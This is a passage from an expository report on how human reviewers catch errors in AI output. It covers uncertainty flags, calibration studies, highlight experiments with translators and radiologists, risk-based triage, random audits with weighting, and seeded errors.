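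In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared versions of all four on trivia and science questions. When a model got a question wrong, they sampled 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if every sample repeated it. The table gives the range of *AUROC* scores across four small open models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5.

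| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Errors the model repeats every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Model's own rating of whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on similar questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Disagreement between a model's answers to the same question is a good sign of error when the errors vary, but it misses errors that the model repeats every time. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small model gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its invented answers. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that confidently repeated errors are harder to detect than other errors.

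Training a detector doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on labels that record how often repeated samples fail to support a claim, so an error that appears in every sample can be labeled as certain. The detector's AUROC of at least 0.91 partly measures how well it predicts the results of repeated sampling.

Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. They tested models from 2024, so this may not hold for current ones. If it does, flags will cover a smaller share of errors as models improve.

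Consulting a second model helps, because different models often repeat different errors. Adding a probe on another model raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. A second model may help less with current models, though. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found that six companies' flagship models tended to fail on the same questions, although how strongly their failures correlated depended on how the answers were scored.

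### How well stated confidence predicts errors

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) measures calibration in two ways. The calibration gap is average confidence minus accuracy. It can be zero even if a model is far too confident on half the questions and far too doubtful on the rest, because the errors cancel out. The Brier score avoids this by averaging (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

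Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who guesses on four-choice questions and always states 25% confidence averages 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105). These scores are a poor guide to ordinary work because newer models have replaced most of those tested and a quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable.

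There is some evidence that models are getting better at estimating their own accuracy. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models available in June overstated their accuracy, by up to 29 percentage points, while the leading models in July were nearly calibrated. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 0.1 points.

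But good calibration on one task doesn't carry over to others. On Sánchez's questions about financial documents, the same model's confidence averaged about 98% and its accuracy was 79%. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) gave a version of that model 87 open problems in geometry. The model estimated its chance of solving each one at 62% on average, and it solved 10% of them. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, because the model had picked problems that it rated at 50% or better, which favors overestimates.

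Badly calibrated confidence can still be useful for ranking. The 17 problems that the model gave at least a 75% chance of success included four of the nine it solved, and the AUROC was 0.71. A reviewer could use such scores to decide what to check first. Putting them straight into the expected-loss rule would be a mistake, because a stated 38% chance of failure corresponded to an actual chance of 90%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction for agents.

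Sometimes a model's confidence doesn't even rank correct outputs above wrong ones. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three late-2025 models to judge code patches written by the same models. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, and 72% of the judgments on failed patches gave at least a 70% chance of success. Telling the models to look for bugs cut this to 45%. For one of the three, however, confidence fell equally on good and bad patches, so the instruction didn't help it tell them apart. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow test of guessing a writer's age, confidence was uninformative or misleading for five of six models.

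### Recall and precision

Turning a confidence score into a flag requires choosing a threshold. The flag's *recall* is the share of errors it covers, and its *precision* is the share of flagged items that are wrong. Sánchez's data show how differently one threshold can work for two models. The counts below assume a flag on every answer with stated confidence below 90%. They come from the harder version of the test, in which the model had to find the relevant documents among many irrelevant ones.

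| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a stated confidence | 118 | 123 |
| Wrong answers | 23 | 26 |
| Answers flagged | 37 | 5 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 14 | 4 |
| Recall | 61% | 15% |
| Precision | 38% | 80% |

A reviewer who relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's uncertainty flags would miss 22 of the 26 errors in its answers. The reviewer might still conclude that the flags work well, because nearly all of them were justified.

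Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more, so flagging answers below 80% would have caught 28% of the wrong ones. These figures use the study's original automatic scoring, which marked some correct answers wrong. Under a provisional corrected scoring, about half of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more, so the same flag would have caught about half.

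### Professional translators with and without highlights

High recall helps only if people respond to the flags. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested this with 42 professional translators, 24 of whom edited machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch in the main experiment. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts. Each translator worked in one of four conditions, with three people per condition in each language:

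- no highlights
- highlights on passages that at least two of three other professionals had changed
- highlights from a detector trained on human error annotations
- highlights where the translation model's own probabilities were unstable

The researchers also planted 13 critical errors in each language. In one, they removed a negation, so a study that had found no significant differences appeared to have found some.

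Editors corrected 44% of the planted errors without highlights, 63% with the professionals' highlights and 60% with either kind of automatic highlight. The paper describes this as "16-20% more", but those are percentage points, and the relative increase is roughly 40%. With six editors per condition, one or two unusually careful people could account for a good part of the difference. The probability-based highlights covered every planted error in both languages, yet editors still left 40% of the errors in place.

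The trained detector missed some of the planted errors, so its results can be split to show how editors handled errors with and without highlights.

| Highlighted by the trained detector | Planted errors | Corrected by editors without highlights | Corrected by editors with this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both languages | 6 | 61% | 78% |
| In one language | 4 | 21% | 52% |
| In neither | 3 | 39% | 36% |

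On average, editors with highlights did about as well on the three unhighlighted errors as editors without highlights, but the results differed by error. All six editors without highlights corrected an added phrase, compared with three of the six with highlights. Editors with highlights corrected the other two errors, both wrong acronyms, more often. One of these acronyms was in the same segment as an error that was highlighted in Italian, which may have drawn attention to it. Three errors and six editors are too few to show whether people neglect what isn't highlighted.

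Across all edits, highlights seem to have concentrated the Dutch translators' editing in the highlighted text but increased the Italian translators' editing everywhere. Dutch translators with highlights changed 5 to 11% of the unhighlighted text, depending on the condition and subject, while those without highlights changed 8 to 17% of the same text. For Italian, the figures were 5 to 18% with highlights and 2 to 7% without. Sarti and colleagues suggest a cultural difference, but each language's baseline without highlights comes from only three people.

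Editing less text doesn't necessarily make the result worse, so the errors that remained matter more than the amount of editing. Other translators checked 148 randomly chosen segments. The table gives the average number of major errors they found.

| | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited translation | 55 | 39 |
| Edited without highlights | 19 | 24 |
| Edited with the professionals' highlights | 6 | 32 |
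| Edited with the trained detector's highlights | 28 | 30 |
| Edited with probability-based highlights | 42 | 18 |

In three of four comparisons, more major errors remained when translators had automatic highlights than when they had none. Differences between individual translators could explain both this result and the gain on planted errors. Still, this result is a strong reason not to treat that gain as proof of better translations overall. Overall quality scores differed little between conditions.

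Highlights didn't reliably save time either. Two thirds of the translators who had them worked more slowly on medical texts than they later did without highlights, taking up to twice as long. The same proportion worked faster on social media posts, by up to three times. Medical highlights may have prompted slow terminology checks, while style problems were quick to fix.

Most translators said that the highlights weren't useful, hadn't influenced their editing and hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Editors left at least 70% of the automatically highlighted text unchanged, which supports that complaint. But the results for planted errors suggest that the highlights influenced people more than they realized.

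### Highlights in code and in reasoning

An older experiment suggests that the usefulness of a highlight depends on what it predicts. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers worked with AI code completions. Highlighting the tokens that a programmer was most likely to edit led to faster work and more targeted changes. Participants preferred these highlights to ones that marked the lowest-probability tokens, as some commercial tools did. They also pointed out that no highlight can show missing code.

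Later work flags whole claims instead of single tokens, as in *SpanUQ*, or highlights evidence instead of doubt. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers in which highlights linked the model's reasoning to facts in the question. They worked nearly 25% faster, but the highlights made them more inclined to believe an answer was right. Reviewers may take highlighted evidence as a sign that someone has already checked the answer, and they could read a missing uncertainty flag the same way.

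### When do flags do more harm than good?

Suppose flags cover a share r of the errors. Reviewers catch a share h_f of the flagged errors and h_u of the unflagged ones, and they caught h₀ of all errors before there were flags. Flags raise the catch rate only if

r·h_f + (1 − r)·h_u > h₀

In an illustrative case, reviewers catch 50% of errors without flags. When flags cover half the errors, reviewers catch 70% of the flagged ones. The flags then reduce the total number of errors caught if reviewers catch less than 30% of the unflagged ones (h_u). This break-even point depends heavily on recall, the share of errors that the flags cover.

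| Recall of the flags | Flags do harm if h_u falls below |
|---|---|
| 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 80% | Never, at these catch rates |

If flags mark 28% of errors, an eight-point drop in reviewers' catch rate for unflagged errors cancels out a twenty-point gain for flagged ones.

The formula gives all errors equal weight. To account for stakes, r can instead stand for the share of expected loss that the flags cover. If flags cover half the errors but only 20% of the loss, because the more damaging errors are in output the AI rated as confident, the break-even point rises from 30% to 45%. The formula also leaves out time. A team might reasonably accept the same catch rate if flags let it finish much sooner.

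### Evidence from medical imaging

Direct measurements of h_u are scarce. The closest come from computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas on a medical image. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed a finding, which puts h_u at about 30%.

That doesn't show that the AI made readers overlook those findings. They may have been hard to see, so readers working alone might have missed 70% of them too. To measure neglect, a researcher needs catch rates for the same errors with and without flags. If b_f and b_u are the unaided catch rates for the errors that flags cover and miss, flags help when

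r(h_f − b_f) > (1 − r)(b_u − h_u)

The left side is the gain on flagged errors, and the right side is the loss on the others. In the ultrasound study, AI assistance raised readers' overall AUROC from 0.69 to 0.90, so the gain was larger than any loss.

Experts can find things that software misses. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times and were right 76 times, including on 52 fractures or other findings it had missed. These cases were selected because people disagreed with the AI, so they can't be used to estimate what share of its errors people catch. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* (2022) reports that at least one reader found 12 of the 13 chest lesions that the software hadn't marked, but other readers may have missed them.

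Readers in the same study also made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct flags. They accepted only 67% of the correct marks on lesions they had first missed. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis Improves the Detection of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer on Multiparametric-MRI* (2021), readers found 61.4% of lesions both with and without the software's marks, although the software alone found 45 of 51 (88%).

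False marks can mislead people too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), inexperienced readers rated 63% of readings as unremarkable when they worked alone, but 23% when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers didn't change their ratings. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) discusses the possibility that a wrong mark may also lead people to stop searching too soon.

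Low precision is tolerable if reviewers can dismiss a flag quickly and have already done their own search. Mammography provides some support for this. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review, US regulators required radiologists to interpret a digital mammogram before seeing the software's marks. In one study, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks, yet the number of cancers found rose by 19.5%.

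Marks seem to work less well when people have to request them. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), participants requested marks on only 34% of trials and benefited little, while a mode without that choice improved their search overall. Like felt stakes, flags on request may fail because reviewers don't ask about what already looks fine to them.

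### Telling reviewers where the AI fails

A description of an AI's typical failures can cover errors that its confidence doesn't reveal. For example, a developer who knows that a coding agent often confuses refunds with cancellations can test a refund even when the agent sounds certain. Blanchard and colleagues report that in experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on AI appropriately in three domains. General warnings that an AI can make mistakes have had weaker and more mixed effects.

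In SEEV's terms, a description corrects a reviewer's expectancy. But someone has to find the failures first, and a description based on errors reviewers reported will leave out the ones they never noticed. It can also narrow attention, as a highlight can, so researchers should test whether people catch fewer errors of the kinds it doesn't mention.

### Adding flags to review by stakes

When reviewers check the outputs that feel high-stakes, flags help most by marking errors in outputs that look routine. In the hypothetical queue of 1,000 outputs, 25 routine-looking outputs contained errors that accounted for 125 units of expected loss, and reviewers almost never checked these outputs. Flags with a recall of 28% would direct reviewers to errors that account for about 35 of those units.

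This assumes that a model's confidence is unrelated to how routine its output looks. The two could easily be related, since a familiar-looking command or a fluent paragraph may get both a high confidence score and a quick approval. Flags would then miss the same errors that reviewers miss when they check where the stakes feel high, and the lack of a flag would give reviewers another reason not to look. An independent detector, such as a second model that works from the source, is less likely to have this problem.

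Reviewing by flags alone would be riskier than reviewing by both stakes and flags. In the same queue, reading every high-stakes output averted 300 of the 480 units of expected loss. If recall were 28% in every group, reading only flagged outputs would avert at most 134 units, even if reviewers read all of them and caught every flagged error. Recall would have to exceed 62.5% for flags alone to do better. Reviewers should keep reading high-stakes outputs that have no flag, preferably before they see the flags, and use the flags to decide what else to read.

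Checking only flagged items measures the precision of the flags, not their recall. To measure recall, a team also has to check some unflagged outputs against the source, including for omissions. Omissions made up 54% of one AI scribe's errors. Highlights can't mark missing text, so their recall in that case could be at most 46%. With the illustrative catch rates of 70% for flagged errors and 50% without flags, highlights with 46% recall would reduce the total number of errors caught if reviewers found fewer than a third of the unflagged ones.

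## Risk-based triage and random audits

An organization can use *triage*, a rule that decides which outputs get human review and how much, instead of leaving that choice to its reviewers. A typical rule scores every output and sends the highest-scoring ones to reviewers until they run out of time. If an AI system writes 10,000 outputs a week and reviewers have time for 1,000, the 1,000 with the highest scores get a full review and the other 9,000 go out without review.

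A good triage rule can correct for how high the stakes feel, because it gives equally risky commands the same priority even if one looks routine and the other alarming. But a bad rule can do more lasting damage than a reviewer's bad habit, because a reviewer who mostly ignores routine outputs will still check one now and then, while a fixed cutoff that excludes them does so every time.

### Scores for error, harm and effort

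A score can predict how likely an output is to be wrong, how much harm an error in it would do, or how much effort people will spend reviewing it. Under the expected-loss rule, the value of an hour of review is the average loss the review averts divided by the hours it takes, so higher predicted effort lowers an output's priority, other things equal. A team that starts with the outputs with the highest predicted effort is therefore working against the rule, unless those outputs are also more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if wrong.

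Suppose one pull request renames a variable in 2,000 places. It takes two hours to review and has a 1% chance of an error that would cause a loss of 10 units. Another changes five lines of access rules. It takes five minutes to review and has a 5% chance of an error that would cause a loss of 100 units. If reviewers catch half the errors in both, reviewing the renaming averts 0.025 units of loss per hour and reviewing the access rules averts 30, but an effort score would rank the renaming first.

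Predicted error and predicted harm can also conflict. According to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) judged one of its systems for selecting tax returns to audit mainly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that find nothing to correct. For a pilot of a newer model, the IRS measured the revenue from the audits. A return with a $500 mistake and one with a $50,000 mistake count equally towards the no-change rate, but not towards revenue.

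### Predicting effort and predicting errors in agents' code

Researchers have used AIDev, a collection of pull requests from AI agents, to predict review effort and what happens to code after merging. They usually report the *AUC*, another name for AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried to identify the 20% of pull requests that would attract the most reviews and comments. Their model used only what a maintainer can see when a pull request opens, such as the number of changed lines and the file types. On pull requests from a later period, it had an AUC of 0.958, compared with 0.933 for size alone. A team that examined the 20% of pull requests with the highest scores would have found 69% of the high-effort ones.

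The model's AUC fell to about 0.83 on repositories it hadn't seen before, and the AUC for size alone fell to 0.65. Size therefore seems to predict effort very well within a familiar set of projects and agents, but is a mediocre predictor elsewhere.

*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Its models explained only 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. But picking out the busiest fifth of pull requests is easier than predicting an exact number of comments, and time to merge is mostly waiting.

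The larger problem is that Dao and colleagues' score counts a pull request that nobody read as low-effort, whatever errors it contains. About 61% of agents' pull requests in the popular part of AIDev had no recorded review activity, so the score partly reflects where reviewers have chosen to look. Dao and colleagues suggest fast-tracking simple fixes and quickly rejecting large changes that come without a plan. That could save maintainers a lot of time, but small changes with serious errors would get even less scrutiny than they do now.

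Rahman and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tried to predict whether anyone would modify a file of agent-written code after it was merged. Their model used the words in the code, such as variable and function names, from 14,598 files, and had an AUC of 0.671. Their best model for predicting when the modification would happen did only slightly better than chance.

The scores of 0.958 for effort and 0.671 for errors don't show that effort is easy to predict and errors are hard to predict. Rahman and Shihab tested their model on repositories that weren't in its training data, so their score is more fairly compared with Dao and colleagues' 0.83. The effort model also used the size of each change, while the error model used only the words. In a revised version of their study, Rahman and Shihab report that a file's size and recent history predict modification better than its code does.

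Developers also modify code for reasons other than errors. They later modified 83% of the files, often to add features or keep up with changes elsewhere. For example, the model correctly predicted that developers would modify a file that connected to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but developers have to update such files whenever the service changes. A triage rule that used this score would send reviewers to code that changes often, whether or not it was wrong.

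A score that predicted bug fixes instead would track errors more closely, but researchers first have to identify which changes are bug fixes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared ways of classifying why developers had modified code. Agreement with human labels, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.38 for rules that look for keywords such as "fix" and 0.69 to 0.72 for three language models. Under the keyword rules, but not the language models, developers appeared to modify code by the agent Devin for different reasons than they modify human code. A triage model trained on keyword labels could therefore direct reviewers based on a difference that doesn't exist.

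None of these studies trained a model on verified errors. They show that review effort is fairly predictable, but not how well a score could predict which merged changes are wrong.

### A simulation of food-benefit review

A simulation from November 2026 tests triage on a problem with a clearer measure of error. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states will have to cover part of the benefits themselves if their payment error rate is 6% or higher. This rate is the dollars overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. To get below 6%, states can have experienced staff check cases before paying benefits, but the staff can't check every detail of every case.

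*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compared three ways to direct those checks, using government records of cases that auditors had already examined. The 27 jurisdictions below are those whose payment error rates started at 6% or higher.

| Approach | How staff choose what to check | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | Search the cases most likely to contain an error | 25 of 27 |
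| AI flags | Check specific discrepancies that an AI system marks | 19 of 27 |
| Combined | Check flags first, then search unflagged cases by risk | 26 of 27 |

Chohlas-Wood assumed how well the AI and staff would perform, without having an AI system read case files or staff check flags. The AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case's documents, and 80% of its flags would be right. Checking a flag would take five minutes and correct a real error 80% of the time. Searching one part of a case without a flag, such as earned income, would take ten minutes and correct the errors there 50% of the time.

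AI flags alone reached fewer targets, mainly because some errors don't show up in the documents. If an applicant never mentions a second job, the AI has nothing to compare with the stated income. Even for visible errors, flags could correct at most 64% (80% of 80%). In Massachusetts, staff ran out of useful flags while the state was still above 6%. Adding ordinary searches brought more jurisdictions below the threshold because they could find some of the remaining errors.

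The combined approach missed the target only in the District of Columbia, where it eliminated 55% of error dollars and needed to eliminate about 57%. This was partly because the simulated staff never searched the rest of a case after checking its flags, a pattern familiar from research on flags. When staff also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions reached the target, though usually at a higher cost.

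Reviewing by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as the combined approach in the median jurisdiction. The combined approach's advantage comes largely from the assumptions. An hour of checking flags corrects 7.7 errors on average, while an hour of ordinary searching corrects errors in at most three parts of cases. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of ordinary searches from 50% to 80%, the cost ratio fell from about 7 to 2.8.

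The combined approach remained cheaper in most jurisdictions under every set of assumptions tested. But AI flags alone could bring anywhere from 14 to 27 jurisdictions below 6%, depending on which errors the AI could detect. Only a trial on real case files could narrow that range.

### How auditors check what targeting skips

Accountants, lawyers and tax agencies have used triage for decades, and each profession has ways to check what its triage lets through.

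Auditors of company accounts estimate their risk of missing a serious misstatement by multiplying three probabilities: that a figure would be wrong without safeguards, that the company's own controls would fail to catch it, and that the auditor would miss it too. They test most heavily where the first two are high. However, international auditing standards require some direct testing of every material type of transaction and balance, even where the assessed risk is low, because the assessment may be wrong.

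The collapse of the telephone company WorldCom in 2002 illustrates the danger of relying on a risk assessment. Investigators for its board criticized the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, for concentrating on risks and controls instead of testing the accounting records. WorldCom's internal auditors went through the entries and found about $3.8 billion of running costs that the company had recorded as investments. They weren't sampling at random, so the case is weaker evidence for random audits.

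Lawyers face a similar problem in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents from a collection that may contain millions. Keyword searches or software select the documents likely to be relevant. To find out what the selection missed, lawyers can run an elusion test, in which they review a random sample of the documents that weren't selected.

Random audits can show that reviewers missed far more than they thought. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron studied lawyers who used keyword searches to prepare a case and believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron sampled documents that the searches hadn't returned and estimated that the lawyers had found about 20%.

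Even a low error rate among discarded documents can mean that many relevant ones were missed. In a 2013 lawsuit over hip implants made by Biomet, keyword searches reduced 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million. A random sample suggested that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the discarded documents were relevant, or roughly 86,000 to 207,000. The judge still declined to make the company start again, partly because of the cost.

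The IRS selects about 15,000 tax returns a year at random for research audits, which examine nearly every line, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). It runs far more operational audits, which target returns that look suspicious and usually cover only a few issues. The IRS uses the research audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, discover new kinds of noncompliance and train some of the models that select returns for operational audits.

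Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used nearly 72,000 random audits to study what the IRS's targeting missed. They looked at people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. The IRS had mainly targeted claimants who seemed to be claiming too much in credits. But the largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who had substantial business income and reported so little of it that they appeared to qualify. Overclaimed credits were only part of what these people owed, so a score built around credits gave them low priority.

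That choice of score also affected whom the IRS audited. The IRS doesn't record race, but Elzayn and colleagues estimated that it audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. If it had selected the same number of people by predicted total unpaid tax, the rates would have been 0.45% and 1.71%. The targeted audits alone couldn't have revealed this, because they contained too little information about people the IRS hadn't selected.

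Random selection doesn't help when auditors can't recognize the error. Equitable Growth's *Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution* reports that random audits detected extremely little evasion among the top 0.1% of earners. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) compared the random audits with other enforcement efforts and found that the random audits had missed evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits pass directly to their owners. An audit of AI output has the same weakness if the auditor has no source to check it against.

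### Measuring a blind spot

A *random audit* of AI output works like an elusion test. It examines outputs drawn by chance, including ones that triage would let through.

Suppose triage sends 1,000 of a week's 10,000 outputs to full review, and reviewers find 60 errors. A manager might be pleased with that rate of about one error per 17 outputs. The team then checks a random 300 of the other 9,000 just as carefully and finds 3 errors.

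| | Outputs | Checked | Errors found | Outputs that each checked one represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to full review | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Let through | 9,000 | 300 | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,300 | 63 | | 150 |

Three errors in 300 is a rate of 1%, which implies about 90 errors among the outputs that triage let through. If so, triage and review together found only 40% of all the errors.

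The estimate is rough because it depends on only three errors. The 95% interval is about 19 to 260 missed errors, so triage and review could have found anywhere from 19% to 76% of the total. A single disputed case would change the estimate by 30. But even the low end implies that there were errors beyond the 60 in the log.

If the team checked 300 outputs and found no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 1% at 95% confidence, which is again about 90 errors among the 9,000. To rule out as few as ten errors, the team would have to check about 2,300 outputs and find no errors.

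### Weighting the results

If the team pooled its results, it would count 63 errors in 1,300 checked outputs, a rate of 4.8%. That rate would imply about 485 errors in the whole week's output, more than three times the proper estimate, because triage chose most of the checked outputs.

Weighting corrects for this. Each error counts as one divided by the probability that the team would select the output containing it:

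estimated errors = Σ 1/π

where the sum runs over the errors found and π is the selection probability. Outputs sent to full review had a probability of 1, so each of their errors counts once. The others had a probability of 300/9,000, or 1/30, so each of their errors counts 30 times. To estimate the total loss, the team replaces the 1 on top with the harm that each error would do.

The method works only if every output has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If a rule exempts all outputs from a trusted department, reviewers can't use weighting to estimate how many errors those outputs contain. A similar problem arises when a reviewer picks a few outputs that "look typical", because nobody knows how likely each output was to be picked.

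### Dividing the sample between groups

A team can often get a better estimate by dividing the unreviewed outputs into groups and sampling each one separately. The best sample size for a group is proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of outputs in the group and p is its expected error rate. If checking takes longer in some groups, the team divides this by the square root of the cost per check. Large groups need more checks, and so do groups in which the team is less sure whether a given output is right.

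Suppose the 9,000 outputs consist of 8,000 ordinary ones, with an expected error rate of 0.5%, and 1,000 that change configuration files, with an expected rate of 5%. Dividing 300 checks in proportion to group size would give the groups 267 and 33. The formula gives them about 216 and 84. If an error in a configuration file does ten times as much harm and the team wants to estimate total loss, it should multiply that group's figure by ten, which changes the split to about 62 and 238.

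The formula needs a guess at the error rates, which the audit is supposed to measure. If the team believes that ordinary outputs are never wrong, the formula assigns them no checks, and the belief goes untested. A minimum number of checks for every group prevents this.

For agents, the team must also decide whether to sample single steps or whole runs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an AI model traced where things went wrong in 95 failed runs. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through, so auditors who read only an agent's last steps would often miss the cause. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. Sampling fewer runs and reading each one in full may be better than sampling many single steps, although the study included only runs that visibly failed.

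### How a triage model repeats its own neglect

Many organizations would naturally train a triage model on the errors they have already found, but this can make an old blind spot permanent.

Suppose a company's AI drafts 5,000 contracts and 5,000 invoices a month, and 2% of each contain an error. Contracts feel more important, so reviewers check 900 contracts and 100 invoices. They find 18 errors in the contracts and 2 in the invoices. The company then trains a model to predict errors using all 10,000 documents, and labels every document without a recorded error as correct.

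| | Contracts | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Actual errors | 100 | 100 |
| Checked in the first month | 900 | 100 |
| Errors found in the first month | 18 | 2 |
| Error rate the model learns | 0.36% | 0.04% |
| Checked in the second month | 1,000 | 0 |
| Errors found in the second month | 20 | 0 |

The model learns to rate contracts as nine times as risky as invoices, although the two are equally risky. In the second month it assigns all 1,000 reviews to contracts, and reviewers find 20 errors in them and none in invoices. The new data seem to confirm the model's ranking, while about 100 faulty invoices go out every month.

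Training only on documents that someone checked would remove the worst of this bias, since reviewers found errors in 2% of the documents they checked of each kind. But with only 100 invoices checked, there is a 13% chance that none would contain an error. The model could then rate invoices as safe and stop sending them for review, and the company would never collect the data needed to correct the model.

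A random sample breaks this cycle because the model no longer selects the documents it learns from. One of the main IRS models for choosing operational audits learns only from the random research audits. Chohlas-Wood's risk model also learned from randomly selected cases, which federal rules require states to review in detail every month. A company that has only its own review logs can't use this approach until it draws a random sample.

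There is some evidence that neglect won't always get worse in this way. In Henderson and colleagues' simulation of nine years of audits, a policy that always chose the returns with the highest predicted unpaid tax recovered the most money. They suggest that the model's mistakes and yearly changes in the returns led the policy to select different kinds of return anyway. But the simulation began with two years of random audits, which is better starting data than most companies' review logs would provide. The policy also gave a badly biased estimate of total unpaid tax, so the IRS wouldn't have known how much it was missing.

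### Seeded errors

Random audits measure the errors that triage lets through, but not how many errors reviewers miss in the outputs that triage sends them. A team can measure those misses by planting errors of its own, known as *seeded errors*.

Suppose the team plants 50 errors among the 1,000 outputs in full review, and reviewers catch 30 of them, or 60%. If reviewers catch real errors at the same rate, the 60 they found came from a total of about 100. The 95% range for that total is about 82 to 133, counting only the chance variation in how many of the 50 planted errors were caught. Triage let through about 90 more real errors, so the whole process found roughly a third of about 190.

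The team can also plant errors among all 10,000 outputs before triage. Suppose triage then sends 25 of the 50 planted errors to review, and reviewers catch 15. The process has caught 30% of the planted errors, and the team can see that triage missed 25 and reviewers missed 10.

These figures are reliable only to the extent that seeded errors resemble real ones. In the experiment with the gym software, participants usually fixed the billing defect but almost never fixed the conflicts defect. A team would therefore rate its reviewers much higher if it seeded errors like the billing defect than if it seeded errors like the conflicts defect.

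Planted errors may also be unusually easy for triage to catch. If the triage score depends on the AI's confidence, the model may assign a low probability to a wrong number that a person inserted, but it will not do so for a false claim it consistently produces. Copying real errors from past audits makes the test more realistic but leaves out the kinds of error that nobody has found yet.

Seeding can also change the behavior it measures. In this example, 50 extra errors would raise the number in front of reviewers by about half, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. That may be a welcome side effect, but the measured catch rate is probably higher than the rate in weeks without seeding. The team also has to remove every seeded error before anyone relies on the output, because any that remain will cause the same kind of harm as real errors.

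### The case against random audits

One objection to random audits is that they take more reviewer time for each error found. In the 10,000-output example, full review found one error for every 17 outputs checked, and the random audit found one for every 100. Careful audits also take longer than ordinary reviews. Thomson Reuters quotes IRS researcher Tom Hertz as saying that research audits take about 18 hours each. Critics of the IRS program also say that random audits burden taxpayers who have done nothing wrong. This is less of a concern for AI output, although an audit can still delay someone's benefits or medical results.

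If the team had to fit the audit into its existing budget, it could drop the 300 lowest-ranked outputs from full review and check 300 random ones instead. If the dropped outputs contained nine errors and the random ones about three, the team would find about six fewer errors that week. In return, it would learn that it had been missing more errors than it found, and might discover which kinds of output contained them. If the output changed slowly, the team wouldn't need to repeat the audit every week.

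Henderson and colleagues provide the best evidence about this trade-off. They tested several selection policies on real tax records, with each policy choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Below, bias is the average difference between estimated and true unpaid tax, and spread is how much a single estimate typically varied.

| How the policy chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found nothing |
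|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amount first | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
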